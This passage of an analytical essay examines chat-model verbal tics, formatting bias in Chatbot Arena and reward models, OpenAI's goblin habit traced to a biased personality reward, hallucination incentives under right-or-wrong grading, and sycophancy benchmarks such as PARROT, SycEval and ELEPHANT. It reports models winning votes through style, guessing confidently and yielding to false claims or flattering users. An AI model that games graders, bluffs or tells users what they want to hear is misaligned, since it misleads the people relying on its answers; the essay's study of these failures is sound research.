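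The formula also shows why later counts could mislead. If the share of abstracts that went through a model doubled from 15% to 30% while $m-q$ fell from 0.2 to 0.1, the excess would stay at 3 percentage points, and the habit would seem unchanged although it had halved. Counts could also fall without any change in the model, because authors who have heard jokes about "delve" may delete it, which lowers $m$. Kobak and colleagues suspect that native English speakers are already better at spotting and removing such words. A decline in "delve" after June 2024 would therefore be weak evidence that developers had fixed anything. A better test would be to give successive models the same writing tasks and count the word in their raw output.

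The em dash, which many readers now treat as a sign of machine writing, needs this kind of test even more. The PubMed study counted only words. Skilled writers also used the dash freely long before ChatGPT, so a fair test should compare a model's rate with the human rate in the same genre.

### Layout and the Arena leaderboard

Chat models also tend to use bulleted lists, headings and bold text. These habits could raise a model's rank on Chatbot Arena. *Does style matter?* (2024) describes how LMSYS, the group behind the leaderboard, tried to separate style from content.

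The usual Arena score comes from the Bradley-Terry model, which the report introduced for reward models. Style control adds terms for four features of the responses: length in tokens, number of headings, number of bold elements and number of lists. The chance that model $A$ beats model $B$ becomes

$$P(A \text{ beats } B)=\sigma\Big(\beta_A-\beta_B+\sum_{k=1}^{4}\gamma_k z_k\Big),\qquad z_k=\text{norm}\!\left(\frac{f_k^A-f_k^B}{f_k^A+f_k^B}\right)$$

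Here $\beta_A$ and $\beta_B$ are the models' strengths, $f_k^A$ is the amount of feature $k$ in model $A$'s response, and $\gamma_k$ measures how much that feature sways voters. Dividing by the sum makes the difference proportional, so 20 extra tokens matter much more when the other response has 20 tokens than when it has 500. "Norm" rescales each feature so that the coefficients can be compared. The leaderboard then ranks models by $\beta$ alone.

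Length had the largest coefficient, 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headings and 0.019 for bold. Between two equally strong models, the one whose response had one extra unit of rescaled length would win about 56% of votes, compared with just under 51% for one extra unit of lists. When LMSYS left length out of the regression, the coefficient for lists rose to 0.111, probably because long responses tend to contain more lists. Much of voters' apparent preference for formatted responses may therefore have been a preference for longer ones.

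The corrections still moved some models a long way in these overall ranks. Models share a rank when their scores are too close to separate.

| Model | Original rank | Controlled for length | Controlled for layout | Controlled for both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o-latest | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
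| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

Two small models, GPT-4o mini and Grok-2 mini, owed part of their high rank to style. On a separate ranking for hard prompts, adjusting for style moved GPT-4o mini from 4th to 11th and Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 2nd to a tie for first.

LMSYS acknowledges that this analysis is observational. A response that explains its reasoning may be both longer and better, and the regression can't separate the effects of length and quality on its success. As with length-controlled AlpacaEval, the correction changes only the ranking, not the answers Grok-2 mini gives its users.

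Style control might still have discouraged developers from using bold text to win votes, but new habits appeared. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* remarks that recent models seem more emotionally expressive than earlier ones. It adds emoji count and a five-step sentiment scale, from very negative to very positive, to the style-control regression.

Some of this style may be deliberate rather than an artifact of training. A company may choose bold text and emojis to suit a product's audience.

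### How little biased data it takes

Zhang and colleagues show how easily layout can also become an artifact by accident. They first tested existing evaluators on 200 pairs of responses for each formatting feature. The responses in each pair were identical except that only one had the feature, so an unbiased evaluator would pick each version half the time. GPT-4 Turbo chose the version with bold text 90% of the time, the one with emojis 87% and the one with lists 76%. In larger sets of comparisons, people also tended to favour bold text and lists, though usually less strongly than GPT-4, and they did not share its preference for emojis and links.

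These biases matter because developers often use a strong model as the judge when they compare training methods. *Style Outweighs Substance* found that judge models' preferences did not correlate with more concrete measures of alignment, so a method can appear to succeed by improving style alone.

Zhang and colleagues then tried to create a bias on purpose. They removed every comparison containing lists or bold from a preference dataset, then added back a few in which the preferred response had one of these features and the other response was the same text without it. They trained a reward model on each mixture and tested each model on the matched pairs.

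| Share of comparisons added | Reward model prefers lists | Reward model prefers bold |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51% | 57.5% |
| 0.14% | 71.5% | 61% |
| 0.35% | 74% | 66% |
| 0.70% | 77.5% | 88% |

The smallest addition, at most about 100 comparisons, was enough to make the reward model clearly favor lists. One reason may be that the responses in each added pair differ only in list formatting. In ordinary data, a bulleted response usually also differs in content, which weakens the signal from formatting. The experiment therefore shows how sensitive a reward model can be to a clean signal, and real datasets may need more biased examples to produce the same effect.

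Training a language model against these reward models made the habits stronger. Direct preference optimization increased the use of bold and lists even when the reward model had seen neither in its preference data, so deleting those examples was not enough to prevent the habit. The effect was larger when the model kept generating new responses for the reward model to score. After one such round on 20,000 prompts, a model was about as biased as one trained on 60,000 prompts in a single pass, and later rounds increased the bias. A model can learn to add a list more easily than to give a better answer, and each round was another chance to reinforce the habit.

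Zhang and colleagues reduced formatting bias in the reward model by adapting ODIN's two output layers, described earlier for length. They used a program to count bold words and list items, then trained one layer's score not to correlate with the counts. This did not work well for bold at first because many training batches contained none, but grouping the pairs that contained it mostly solved the problem. The preference for bold fell from 89% to 50.5% and for lists from 92.5% to 53%, with almost no loss of accuracy on other comparisons. Deleting responses with either feature also reduced the bias, but it discarded 57% of the comparisons and produced a worse reward model.

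The repaired reward model neither favored nor penalized the two features that were measured. Zhang and colleagues also examined a reward model that developers had retrained to remove several other biases. Its preference for bold fell from 95.5% to 77.5%, but its preference for lists rose from 68.5% to 84%.

### The life of the goblin habit

For most tics, outsiders can count the symptom but have to guess at the cause. The goblins in OpenAI's models are the best-documented exception.

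The investigation began after GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025. Users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, so OpenAI checked it for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked colleagues to include them in the check. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. No evaluation score had dropped, and the increases didn't seem alarming at the time.

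Mentions of the creatures became even more frequent with GPT-5.4. A second analysis found them concentrated among users of the Nerdy personality, which produced two-thirds of the goblin mentions. OpenAI reasoned that a habit picked up from the internet would have been spread more evenly. The Nerdy system prompt included a request for "playful use of language", which might account for some of the mentions, but it couldn't explain why they increased from one model to the next.

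OpenAI then used Codex to compare responses to the same task with and without the creature words. The reward for the Nerdy style stood out because, in 76.2% of the datasets audited, it tended to score responses higher when they contained "goblin" or "gremlin".

This reward applied only when the Nerdy prompt was present, but as mentions of the creatures increased during training with the prompt, they increased by nearly the same proportion without it. Reused model outputs also brought these mentions into GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data, where OpenAI found many goblins and gremlins, along with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, though most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

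The solution to the reward-maximization problem given earlier shows how reuse can compound a small bias. Suppose two responses are equally good, but one mentions a goblin and the reward gives it a bonus of $b$ for that. Full optimization multiplies the odds of the goblin version by $e^{b/\beta}$. If $b$ equals $\beta$, odds of 1 in 1,000 become 2.7 in 1,000. If the next model starts from these outputs and receives the same reward, the odds rise to about 7.4 in 1,000, and after a third round to about 20 in 1,000. Real training mixes in much other text, which slows the growth, but the bias can still grow without a large bonus in any round.

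OpenAI found the cause after it had started training GPT-5.5, and employees noticed the model's frequent mentions of goblins as soon as they tested it in Codex. The public learned of the resulting instruction against creature words from a file OpenAI posted on the code-sharing site GitHub. According to Gizmodo's *‘The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us’*, the instruction appeared twice in the prompt. OpenAI published its explanation later that week, on April 29, 2026.

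OpenAI made four repairs:

| Repair | What it changed | Kind of fix |
|---|---|---|
| Retiring the Nerdy personality | Users could no longer choose the setting with most of the mentions | Suppression |
| Instructing GPT-5.5 in Codex | The model was told to avoid the words in one product | Suppression |
| Dropping the reward that favoured creature words | Later models no longer earn more for using them | Removal |
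| Filtering creature words out of training data | Later models have fewer examples to copy | Removal, for the words filtered |

Retiring the personality could eliminate at most about two-thirds of the mentions, since the rest came from other conversations. The two changes to training address the cause, and both are needed because either the old reward or the old outputs could bring the habit back. The filter is more limited because it catches only words that somebody has identified. OpenAI's account includes no counts from a model trained after these changes, so it does not show that they worked.

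Most tics will never get this much attention. Finding the cause took months, even with access to the rewards, the training data and ChatGPT's traffic. The rise was also unusually easy to notice, because people seldom have a reason to mention goblins. A model's overuse of "important" could go unnoticed for much longer.

### One tic and the supply of new ones

Developers can clearly get rid of a particular tic when they try. Whether chat models will stop having tics is a separate question, and success on the first can coexist with failure on the second. If each new generation of a model acquires $\lambda$ noticeable tics, and each tic lasts for $L$ generations on average, the number present at a typical time is

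$$N=\lambda L$$

By Little's law, a result from the mathematics of queues, the average number of tics in a model equals the rate at which new ones appear multiplied by how long each lasts. If a model gains three tics per generation and developers take two generations to clear each one, users will face about six at a time, even though every tic eventually goes. Deleting phrases and adding instructions shortens the time a tic lasts. Reducing the rate at which tics appear requires changes to how developers choose rewards and reuse model outputs.

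So far there is little sign that $\lambda$ has fallen much. While "As an AI language model" was becoming less familiar, readers were learning to spot "delve" and emojis, and goblins began to spread in late 2025. This evidence is rough, since people may also have become better at noticing tics. OpenAI says that the goblin investigation produced new tools for auditing model behaviour and fixing the causes of problems. If the tools reveal biased rewards before a model is released, they could reduce $\lambda$ as well as $L$.

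Counting individual words may also miss a broader similarity between models, which could remain even if a developer removed every overused word. In *Same Voice, Different Lab*, Krishna, Chadalavada and Jo (2026) scored leading models on 144 personality traits, using ratings like those used to rank chess players. All the models converged on a systematic, methodical and analytical manner, and all played down traits such as remorse and sycophancy.

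The low sycophancy score is mildly good news, but it concerns how models come across. A model can sound dry and analytical while agreeing with a user that the capital of Australia is Sydney. A developer could also train a model never to say "Great question!" or "You're absolutely right" and check the result by counting those phrases. That would fix the tic, but the model might still praise the novelist's chapter in plainer words and not mention that the sister's name changes.

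Stylistic tics can count as a success by the lenient standard, because each does little harm and developers can usually suppress one that users complain about. They don't meet the stricter standard, because the process that produces them is still running. A supporter of the forecast also shouldn't count each suppressed phrase as a separate success. A hundred suppressed phrases would raise Laplace's estimate to about 99%, but that estimate would cover only the chance that developers can suppress the next phrase.

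## Hallucination and the scoring of guesses

Kalai and colleagues explain why pretraining leaves a model prone to stating falsehoods and why post-training hasn't fixed this. They argue that hallucination is harder to fix than overuse of the opener "Certainly" because most of the tests that developers compete on reward the guessing behind it. They think a single dedicated test could fix the overuse of "Certainly". Similarly, a developer can train a model to stop writing "delve" without lowering its scores on other tests.

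### Errors from pretraining

Even if the training text contained no false statements, a model fitted to it would still generate some. Kalai and colleagues prove this by comparing generation with the task of judging whether a given statement is valid. Any language model can be used for this task if we count a statement as valid whenever the model gives it a high enough probability. A model that does badly at this task must also generate errors.

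Let $V$ be the set of plausible statements that are valid, including "I don't know", and $E$ the set of plausible errors. Half the statements in the judging test come from the training text and half come at random from $E$. The model accepts a statement if it gives it a probability above $1/|E|$, where $|E|$ is the number of possible errors. Then

$$\text{err}_{\text{generate}} \;\ge\; 2\,\text{err}_{\text{judge}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

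The left-hand side is the probability that the model generates an error, and $\text{err}_{\text{judge}}$ is the share of the test it gets wrong. The last term, $\delta$, measures miscalibration as the difference between the total probability the model gives to the statements it accepts and how often those statements occur in the training text.

The model can fail the judging test by accepting errors or by rejecting valid statements. If it accepts a tenth of the errors in $E$, those errors make up more than a tenth of what it generates, because each has a probability above $1/|E|$. If it instead rejects a tenth of the training text and is calibrated, it gives a tenth of its probability to statements it rejects. Valid statements can account for only a little of that tenth, because there are $|V|$ of them and each rejected one has a probability of at most $1/|E|$. The rest must be errors. Either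 failure affects a tenth of one half of the test, or 5% overall, and implies that about 10% of what the model generates is wrong.

Both correction terms are usually small. Each person has one correct birthday and 364 incorrect ones, so $|V|/|E|$ is tiny for birthdays. Pretraining also tends to make $\delta$ small, because a model that gave too much or too little probability to the statements it accepts could predict text better by rescaling those probabilities. GPT-4, for example, was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards.

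The bound links hallucination to whatever makes statements hard to judge. Sometimes the cause is a weak model. In ten separate trials, DeepSeek-V3 answered "two" or "three" when asked how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", while DeepSeek-R1, which spells the word out as it reasons, answered correctly. Birthdays are harder because they follow no pattern, so even a perfect reasoner can't work out one it has never seen.

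For such arbitrary facts, Kalai and colleagues give a bound based on the singleton rate, the number of facts that appear exactly once divided by the number of training examples. It uses an idea of Alan Turing's: the share of observations seen only once is a good estimate of the chance that the next observation will be new. If 20% of the birthday statements in the training text are about people whose birthday appears nowhere else, then about 20% of fresh birthday statements would be about people the model has no information on. With probability at least 99%,

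$$\text{err}_{\text{generate}} \;\ge\; \text{sr} - \frac{2}{|E_c|} - \frac{35+6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta$$

where $\text{sr}$ is the singleton rate, $|E_c|$ is the number of wrong answers to each question and $N$ is the number of training examples. With a singleton rate of 20%, a hundred million examples and perfect calibration, a model would get at least 18% of birthdays wrong.

This bound doesn't make hallucination inevitable in an assistant. A program that looked up the answers to a fixed list of questions, did sums with a calculator and otherwise answered "I don't know" would never hallucinate. It would be a poor model of how people write, but post-training doesn't have to produce a good one. Santosh Vempala, who presented the work of Kalai and colleagues in a talk, said that post-training could in principle reduce hallucination to zero.

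### Why guessing survives post-training

Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a model's best guess has a probability $p$ of being right, guessing earns $p$ points on average and abstaining earns zero. Guessing therefore has the better expected score whenever $p$ is above zero, even if the guess is a birthday picked at random.

Kalai and colleagues found that nine of the ten influential benchmarks they examined gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, has a model grade answers on a ten-point scale, but its guidelines may rank an admission of ignorance below a passable answer that contains hallucinations. A developer who uses such scores to choose between versions of a model will tend to keep the one that guesses.

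The proposed remedy is to subtract points for wrong answers and tell the model how many. The instructions set a confidence target $t$, and a wrong answer costs $t/(1-t)$ points. The expected score from answering is then

$$p-(1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

which is positive only when $p$ is greater than $t$. At a target of 0.75, a wrong answer costs 3 points. (The paper lists this penalty as 2, but its formula gives 3.) A guess with an even chance of being right has an expected score of $0.5-0.5\times 3=-1$, so the model should abstain. If it is 80% sure, it can expect $0.8-0.2\times 3=0.2$ points and should answer. A target of zero gives ordinary grading.

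Penalties for wrong answers are an old idea, used in earlier versions of the American SAT and in several Indian entrance exams. Kalai and colleagues add that the test should state its confidence target. Otherwise, a cautious model and a bold one each do better under different unstated penalties, and neither is best overall. If the target is stated, a good model can adjust to it, and graders can check whether the model becomes more careful as the target rises. They also want penalties in the main benchmarks, including programming tests, and not only in specialist hallucination tests.

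A blog post by Kalai and colleagues compares two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The first three columns of figures in the table come from the post, and the scores are calculated using the formula.

| Model | No answer | Right | Wrong | Score, no penalty | Score, $t=0.5$ | Score, $t=0.75$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 52% | 22% | 26% | 22 | −4 | −56 |
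| o4-mini | 1% | 24% | 75% | 24 | −51 | −201 |

The older o4-mini looks slightly better on accuracy alone, but it gave nearly three times as many wrong answers. The newer model abstained on about half the questions, and its accuracy was only two points lower. It still scores below zero with either penalty, so it would have scored higher by abstaining every time. However, SimpleQA's instructions did not state these penalties, and the models might have answered differently if they had.

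The figures also help test the claim that one more hallucination benchmark would change little. Suppose that abstaining lowers a model's score by 2 points on every ordinary test and raises it by 47 on a test with a target of 0.5, as here. A developer who averaged one penalized test with ten ordinary ones would still prefer the model that abstains, but with a hundred ordinary ones would prefer the model that guesses. Kalai and colleagues write of "hundreds" of accuracy-based tests, which supports their claim if developers weight all tests equally. A developer who cared more about false statements than about two points of accuracy could give the penalized test more weight.

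### A benchmark that penalizes wrong answers

Two months later, Artificial Analysis released *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), a test that penalizes wrong answers. It has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, law, health, software, science and the humanities. An automated system wrote the questions from authoritative sources and discarded ambiguous or easy ones. Models answer without web search and are told that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer. Another model grades each response as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted.

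If $c$, $p$, $i$ and $a$ are the numbers of responses in those four categories, the net score and the hallucination rate are

$$\text{net score}=100\cdot\frac{c-i}{c+p+i+a},\qquad \text{hallucination rate}=\frac{i}{p+i+a}$$

A wrong answer loses as many points as a right one gains, which corresponds to a confidence target of 0.5. The hallucination rate is the proportion of questions a model answered wrongly, out of those it answered wrongly, answered partially or did not answer.

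In the first results, from November 2025, only three of 36 models had a net score above zero, which is the score a model would get by refusing every question. The highest score was 4.8, from Claude 4.1 Opus.

Scores then rose quickly. The table tracks some leading models on the original questions. Its figures come from Jackson and colleagues, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* leaderboard in April 2026 and early September, and Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026). Some figures for wrong answers, net scores and rates are calculated from other published figures, so there may be small rounding discrepancies.

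| Model | Figures from | Right | Wrong | Net score | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Nov 2025 | 39% | 49% | −10 | 81% |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | Nov 2025 | 36% | 31% | 5 | 48% |
| GPT-5.5 | Apr 2026 | 57% | 37% | 20 | 86% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Apr 2026 | 55% | 22% | 33 | 49% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Sept 2026 | 67% | 24% | 43 | 73% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Sept 2026 | 63% | 19% | 43 | 51% |
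| Gemini 4 Argon | Sept 2026 | 50% | 8% | 42 | 15% |

Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reports results on the revised set of 3,000 questions from October 2026. Google's Carbon model had the top net score, 54, with 58% of answers right and a hallucination rate of 11%. Argon had the lowest hallucination rate, 4%. Its rate on the original questions had been 15%, so the scores of 4.8 in 2025 and 54 in 2026 can be compared only roughly. The rise from 5 to the low forties on the original questions is safer evidence of progress.

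### Knowing most and bluffing most

Claude Fable 5.1 was the most accurate model on the revised test at the start of November 2026. Artificial Analysis lists it with 68% of answers right and a net score of 46, which means that 22% were wrong and the remaining 10% were partial answers or abstentions. Of the 32% it didn't get right, 22 points were wrong answers, a hallucination rate of 69%.

These results are compatible because knowing facts and recognizing what one doesn't know are separate abilities. A model that learns more facts has fewer questions left to guess on, but it may be no more likely to abstain on those. On the original questions, Fable 5.1 gave half as many wrong answers as GPT-5, although its hallucination rate was only 8 points lower. Jackson and colleagues likewise found that larger open models tended to be more accurate but did not consistently have lower hallucination rates.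 Knowing more can even make it harder for a model to judge whether it can answer. In an example from Kalai and colleagues, a model that knows no Māori can easily say that it can't answer a question in the language, while a model that knows a little has to work out whether it knows enough.

A model can have a low hallucination rate without knowing much, since one that always abstained would have a rate of zero. In early September, the lowest rate on the leaderboard, 1%, belonged to MiniCPM5-1B, a model with about a billion weights.

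Argon and Fable 5.1 had the same net score on the revised questions, 46, but Argon got about 48% right and 2% wrong, while Fable got about 68% right and 22% wrong. Under a confidence target of 0.75, with a penalty of 3 for each wrong answer, Argon would score 42 and Fable 2. Without a penalty, Fable would lead by 20 points. Someone brainstorming quiz answers might reasonably choose Fable. A pharmacist looking up a maximum dose without a reference book would be safer with Argon, because about 96% of its clearly right or wrong answers were right, compared with about 76% of Fable's.

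### Limits of the analysis

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* extends a 2024 paper by Kalai and Vempala. *Innovation* (2026), another theoretical paper, points out that the 2024 framework has no "semantic" notion of truth. A statement counts as a fact if the source of the training documents could have produced it. A model trained on Wikipedia would therefore hallucinate whenever it stated something absent from Wikipedia, even if the statement were true. Since a useful model should sometimes say true things that nobody has written down, we can learn less about falsehood from a bound on this kind of hallucination than the word "hallucination" suggests.

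The objection is weaker against the 2025 version, which separates valid statements from errors and allows valid statements to be missing from the training text. But the singleton bound still covers only arbitrary facts that no pattern connects, so it doesn't apply to the many questions people ask chat models about facts that a well-informed reader could partly infer.

The explanation of why hallucination survives post-training has weaker support. Vempala called the work "entirely theoretical". The proof that guessing is the best strategy under right-or-wrong grading is sound, but it doesn't establish that this grading is the main reason models guess. Researchers could test this by training copies of one model with and without a penalty for wrong answers. The comparison of o4-mini with gpt-5-thinking-mini is suggestive, but those models differed in many other ways.

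AA-Omniscience also gives a reason to doubt that stating the rules would be enough. It instructs models to admit ignorance rather than give a wrong answer, yet GPT-5 still answered wrongly in 81% of the cases where it failed to answer correctly. Guessing was apparently already a habit that the prompt did little to change. Models may need to be trained with stated targets before stating them in tests helps much.

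Penalties also suit some tasks better than others. The launch announcement for Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025) argues that nobody should make up facts, but that trying something that might fail can be useful when programming a new feature. If a programmer can run the code and discard it, a failed attempt wastes a few minutes. Kalai and colleagues want penalties in programming benchmarks too, but a high penalty there could make models less likely to try hard problems. A better rule might penalize a model for presenting untested code as finished, but not for trying.

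### Stubborn incentives or a quick repair

One interpretation of this history is that hallucination is hard to fix because the incentives behind it are hard to change. OpenAI published its analysis of those incentives in September 2025. In April 2026 its GPT-5.5 was the most accurate model on AA-Omniscience, but its hallucination rate of about 86% was higher than GPT-5's. Half a year later, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra still had rates of 50% on the revised questions. The developers evidently understood the problem and knew how to measure it, but still released models that guessed at least half the time when they didn't have the right answer.

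The other reading is that hallucination falls quickly once a developer is willing to accept the drawbacks of abstention. Google's models are the best evidence for this. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reports that Gemini 3 Pro took the lead in late 2025 with a net score of 13, although its hallucination rate was 88%. Within a year, the rate on the original questions fell to about 50% with Gemini 3.1 Pro and to 15% with Argon.

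Argon got 5 points fewer right than Gemini 3.1 Pro, a moderate loss, and about 14 points fewer wrong. If the two models knew the same facts, the answers Argon withheld would have been right only about a quarter of the time, and abstaining on them was sensible at any target above roughly 0.25. Carbon later recovered 10 points of accuracy, while its rate rose from 4% to 11%. Google may also have improved Argon's knowledge of its own limits by means unrelated to benchmarks, so the fall in its rate doesn't prove that AA-Omniscience caused it.

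The evidence better supports the second reading on what developers can do, and the first on what they choose to do. Google showed that a leading model can stop most of its bluffing on hard factual questions, but its competitors had not followed by November 2026. Their incentives had begun to change, though, because the composite index that Artificial Analysis uses to rank models now gives a 5% weight to the hallucination rate and 10% to accuracy on the same questions. With those weights, Argon scores 9.6 points from AA-Omniscience and Fable 5.1 about 8.4. But the index also gives 10% to HLE-Diamond, a set of expert questions on which only correct answers count.

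Hallucination is at most a partial success for the forecast about sycophancy. Most leading models still hallucinate on at least half of the hard questions they can't answer, so the fault is hard to call fixed even by a lenient standard. AA-Omniscience also covers only short answers from memory, and a low hallucination rate there doesn't guarantee that a model will avoid inventing a court case in a ten-page memo.

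### Approval as the grade

In the sycophantic version of this problem, the user's approval replaces the grade. Suppose a user states an opinion and the model estimates a probability $q$ that the opinion is right. Agreeing earns approval $a$ and disagreeing earns a smaller amount $b$, whether or not the opinion is right. The model then gets more approval by agreeing at every value of $q$, just as guessing always scores better than abstaining under right-or-wrong grading.

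A penalty $k$ for agreeing with a mistaken user changes this. Agreement now pays only when

$$q>1-\frac{a-b}{k}$$

If agreeing earns 1 point, disagreeing earns 0.4, and the penalty for agreeing when the user is wrong is 3, the model should agree only when it is more than 80% sure that the user is right. If the penalty is no larger than the 0.6 points lost by disagreeing, disagreeing never scores higher than agreeing. Small penalties for sycophancy could therefore have no effect on a model that maximizes this reward.

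If hallucination persisted because of incentives, sycophancy should persist as long as developers heavily reward approval, and a few specialist tests won't change that. If hallucination falls once a developer accepts the drawbacks of reducing it, a developer willing to lose some approval could reduce sycophancy within a few model releases. Anthropic's halving of sycophancy in conversations about relationships, mentioned earlier, fits the second prediction.

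Developers probably have more to lose by reducing sycophancy than by reducing hallucination. When Google's models became more careful, the improvement appeared on a public leaderboard, where buyers could weigh it against the lost accuracy. A developer whose model tells users unwelcome truths may lose some of those users, and will get little credit unless buyers follow a comparable ranking of candour. AA-Omniscience also has an answer key, but a grader judging a model's agreement with a user's business plan would not have one.

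Sycophancy also lacks a safe equivalent of "I don't know". A model that can't recall a birthday does no harm by admitting it, but a model that notices the inconsistency in the novelist's chapter and keeps quiet is being sycophantic. A reward that gave zero for saying nothing and subtracted points for false praise would teach the model to be evasive, so the grader also has to give credit for criticism the user didn't ask for and may not enjoy.

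## What measurements of sycophancy show

Researchers have built many tests of sycophancy, but the tests cover different behaviours, and a model can do well on one and badly on another. Sycophancy has no equivalent of the AA-Omniscience leaderboard, which uses one set of questions to track hallucination across model generations.

### Which behaviours count

Ye and colleagues reviewed 70 papers on AI sycophancy from 2023 to 2026. Their classification distinguishes sycophancy about what the user believes from sycophancy about who the user is. It divides beliefs, which they call positions, into verifiable and subjective ones, and responses to the person into those about traits and those about emotions. It also separates explicit sycophancy, such as open agreement or praise, from implicit sycophancy, which works through framing, omission or tone. The table shows how many papers covered each combination,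 with some papers counted more than once.

| | Verifiable positions | Subjective positions | Traits | Emotions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit | 44 | 30 | 12 | 11 |
| Implicit | 11 | 16 | 1 | 5 |

Researchers have concentrated on the form of sycophancy that is easiest to grade. The most studied case is a model that abandons a correct answer to agree with the user, such as switching from Canberra to Sydney as the capital of Australia. One of the least studied is a model that leaves out a criticism to spare the user's feelings, such as not telling a novelist that the sister's name changes during the story.

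Ye and colleagues also surveyed 106 experts, of whom 94.3% agreed that sycophancy is a significant problem in current AI systems. Most also blamed preference learning, a view that *Don't Blame The Preferences* disputes. The experts then rated 24 behaviours from −3 (highly non-sycophantic) to +3 (highly sycophantic). The reliability of a single expert's ratings was only 0.18 on a scale where 1 is perfect, so one expert's rating of a behaviour is a poor predictor of another's. Averaging the ratings of all 106 experts raised the reliability to 0.96.

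Much of the disagreement concerned subtle behaviour towards the person. Unwarranted praise averaged 1.74, but implicit behaviours, such as a deferential tone or withheld criticism, averaged 0.14, close to neutral. For positions, it made no difference whether the model was explicit or implicit. Some of the disagreement may come from the short descriptions, since leaving out a criticism can be sycophantic or tactful. Even so, a developer could remove everything that most experts recognize as sycophancy and still have a model that doesn't mention the novelist's mistake.

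### Yielding on questions with a known answer

The clearest improvement is in factual questions. *PARROT* (Çelebi, Ezerceli and El Hussieni) tested 22 models on 1,302 multiple-choice questions in 13 subjects, from elementary mathematics to international law. Each model answered every question twice, once in a neutral version and once in a version where a supposed expert confidently endorsed a wrong answer. In the medical questions, for example, the expert was an "experienced physician".

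The main measure is the follow rate, the share of questions on which the model gave the claimed answer in the second version. It includes questions on which the model had already chosen the same wrong answer without pressure. The last column of the table, calculated from the paper's counts, excludes these questions.

| Model | Right, neutral version | Right, with false claim | Follow rate | Switched to the claimed answer |
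|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5-1.5B | 44% | 4% | 94% | 76% |
| GPT-4 | 72% | 18% | 80% | 71% |
| DeepSeek-chat | 81% | 50% | 44% | 38% |
| GPT-4o | 76% | 71% | 16% | 8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 89% | 83% | 11% | 7% |
| GPT-5 | 92% | 93% | 4% | 1% |

GPT-5's answer matched the false claim 47 times, but in 35 of those cases it had made the same mistake in the neutral version. It switched to the claimed answer only 12 times, compared with 920 times for GPT-4. The follow rates, 80% for GPT-4 and 4% for GPT-5, therefore understate the improvement.

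Better knowledge explains little of GPT-4o's greater resistance to false claims. It answered only slightly more questions correctly than GPT-4, yet it changed about 7% of its correct answers to match the false claim, while GPT-4 changed 74%. The main cause is most likely the newer model's post-training.

The result has limits, however. On 100 open-ended science questions, GPT-5 adopted the false claim 14% of the time and GPT-4 63%. These questions were also much harder, which may explain, rather than the format itself, why GPT-5 did worse than in the original format. The claim in PARROT is always false, so the test can't measure whether a model stubbornly rejects correct claims. Newer models are also not always more resistant. For example, Claude Sonnet 5 yielded readily in the test by Shapira and colleagues.

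SycEval, a benchmark by Fanous and colleagues (2025), makes sycophancy look much worse. A model answers a question about mathematics or medicine and then receives a rebuttal, which ranges from a plain contradiction to an argument with an invented citation. SycEval counts a change from wrong to right as sycophancy, as well as a change from right to wrong. According to a summary by Çelebi and colleagues, the overall rate was about 58%, and most of the changes were from wrong to right. A model that switches to a better answer merely because someone objects may be too compliant, but few users would mind getting the better answer.

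Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026), in *FIGS*, repeated the SycEval procedure on 400 questions with GPT-5.6 Luna. GPT-4o graded 93 responses to the strongest rebuttal as sycophantic, while Gemini 3.8 Flash, grading the same responses, found 40. The researchers' own judge model classified 20 of those 40 as not sycophantic, so the researchers read those 20 themselves. In nine, GPT-5.6 Luna had corrected a real mistake. In the other eleven, it had kept a correct answer, and the grader had misread a change of wording. At least half of the apparent sycophancy in this newer model was therefore measurement error.

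### Approval in personal advice

Most people who ask for advice do not state a fact that a grader can check. Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *ELEPHANT*, built a benchmark for such cases around the sociologist Erving Goffman's idea of "face", the self-image that a person wants others to respect. A judge model checks each response for three features: emotional validation ("you're right to feel this way"), indirectness (vague suggestions in place of clear advice), and acceptance of the user's framing. The score for a feature is

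$$S=\frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p\in P}\big(s_{\text{model}}(p)-s_{\text{human}}(p)\big)$$

where $P$ is the set of prompts and each $s$ is 1 if the response to prompt $p$ has the feature and 0 if it doesn't. A score of zero means that the model shows the feature as often as people do.

The prompts include 3,027 general requests for advice and 2,000 posts from the Reddit forum r/AmITheAsshole whose writers the community had judged to be at fault. Another 3,777 are statements with an unsupported assumption, such as "I think my partner doesn't care about me". These statements have no human responses for comparison, so Cheng and colleagues set their baseline at 50%. The table gives scores in percentage points.

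| Prompts | Feature | GPT-4o | GPT-5 | Gemini 1.5 Flash | Average of 11 models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General advice | Validation | +56 | +44 | +52 | +50 |
| General advice | Indirectness | +78 | +32 | +35 | +63 |
| General advice | Accepts framing | +34 | +22 | +16 | +28 |
| Writer at fault | Validation | +76 | +45 | −1 | +50 |
| Writer at fault | Indirectness | +87 | +25 | +31 | +57 |
| Writer at fault | Accepts framing | +34 | +41 | −21 | +34 |
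| Unsupported assumption | Accepts framing | +34 | +45 | +28 | +36 |

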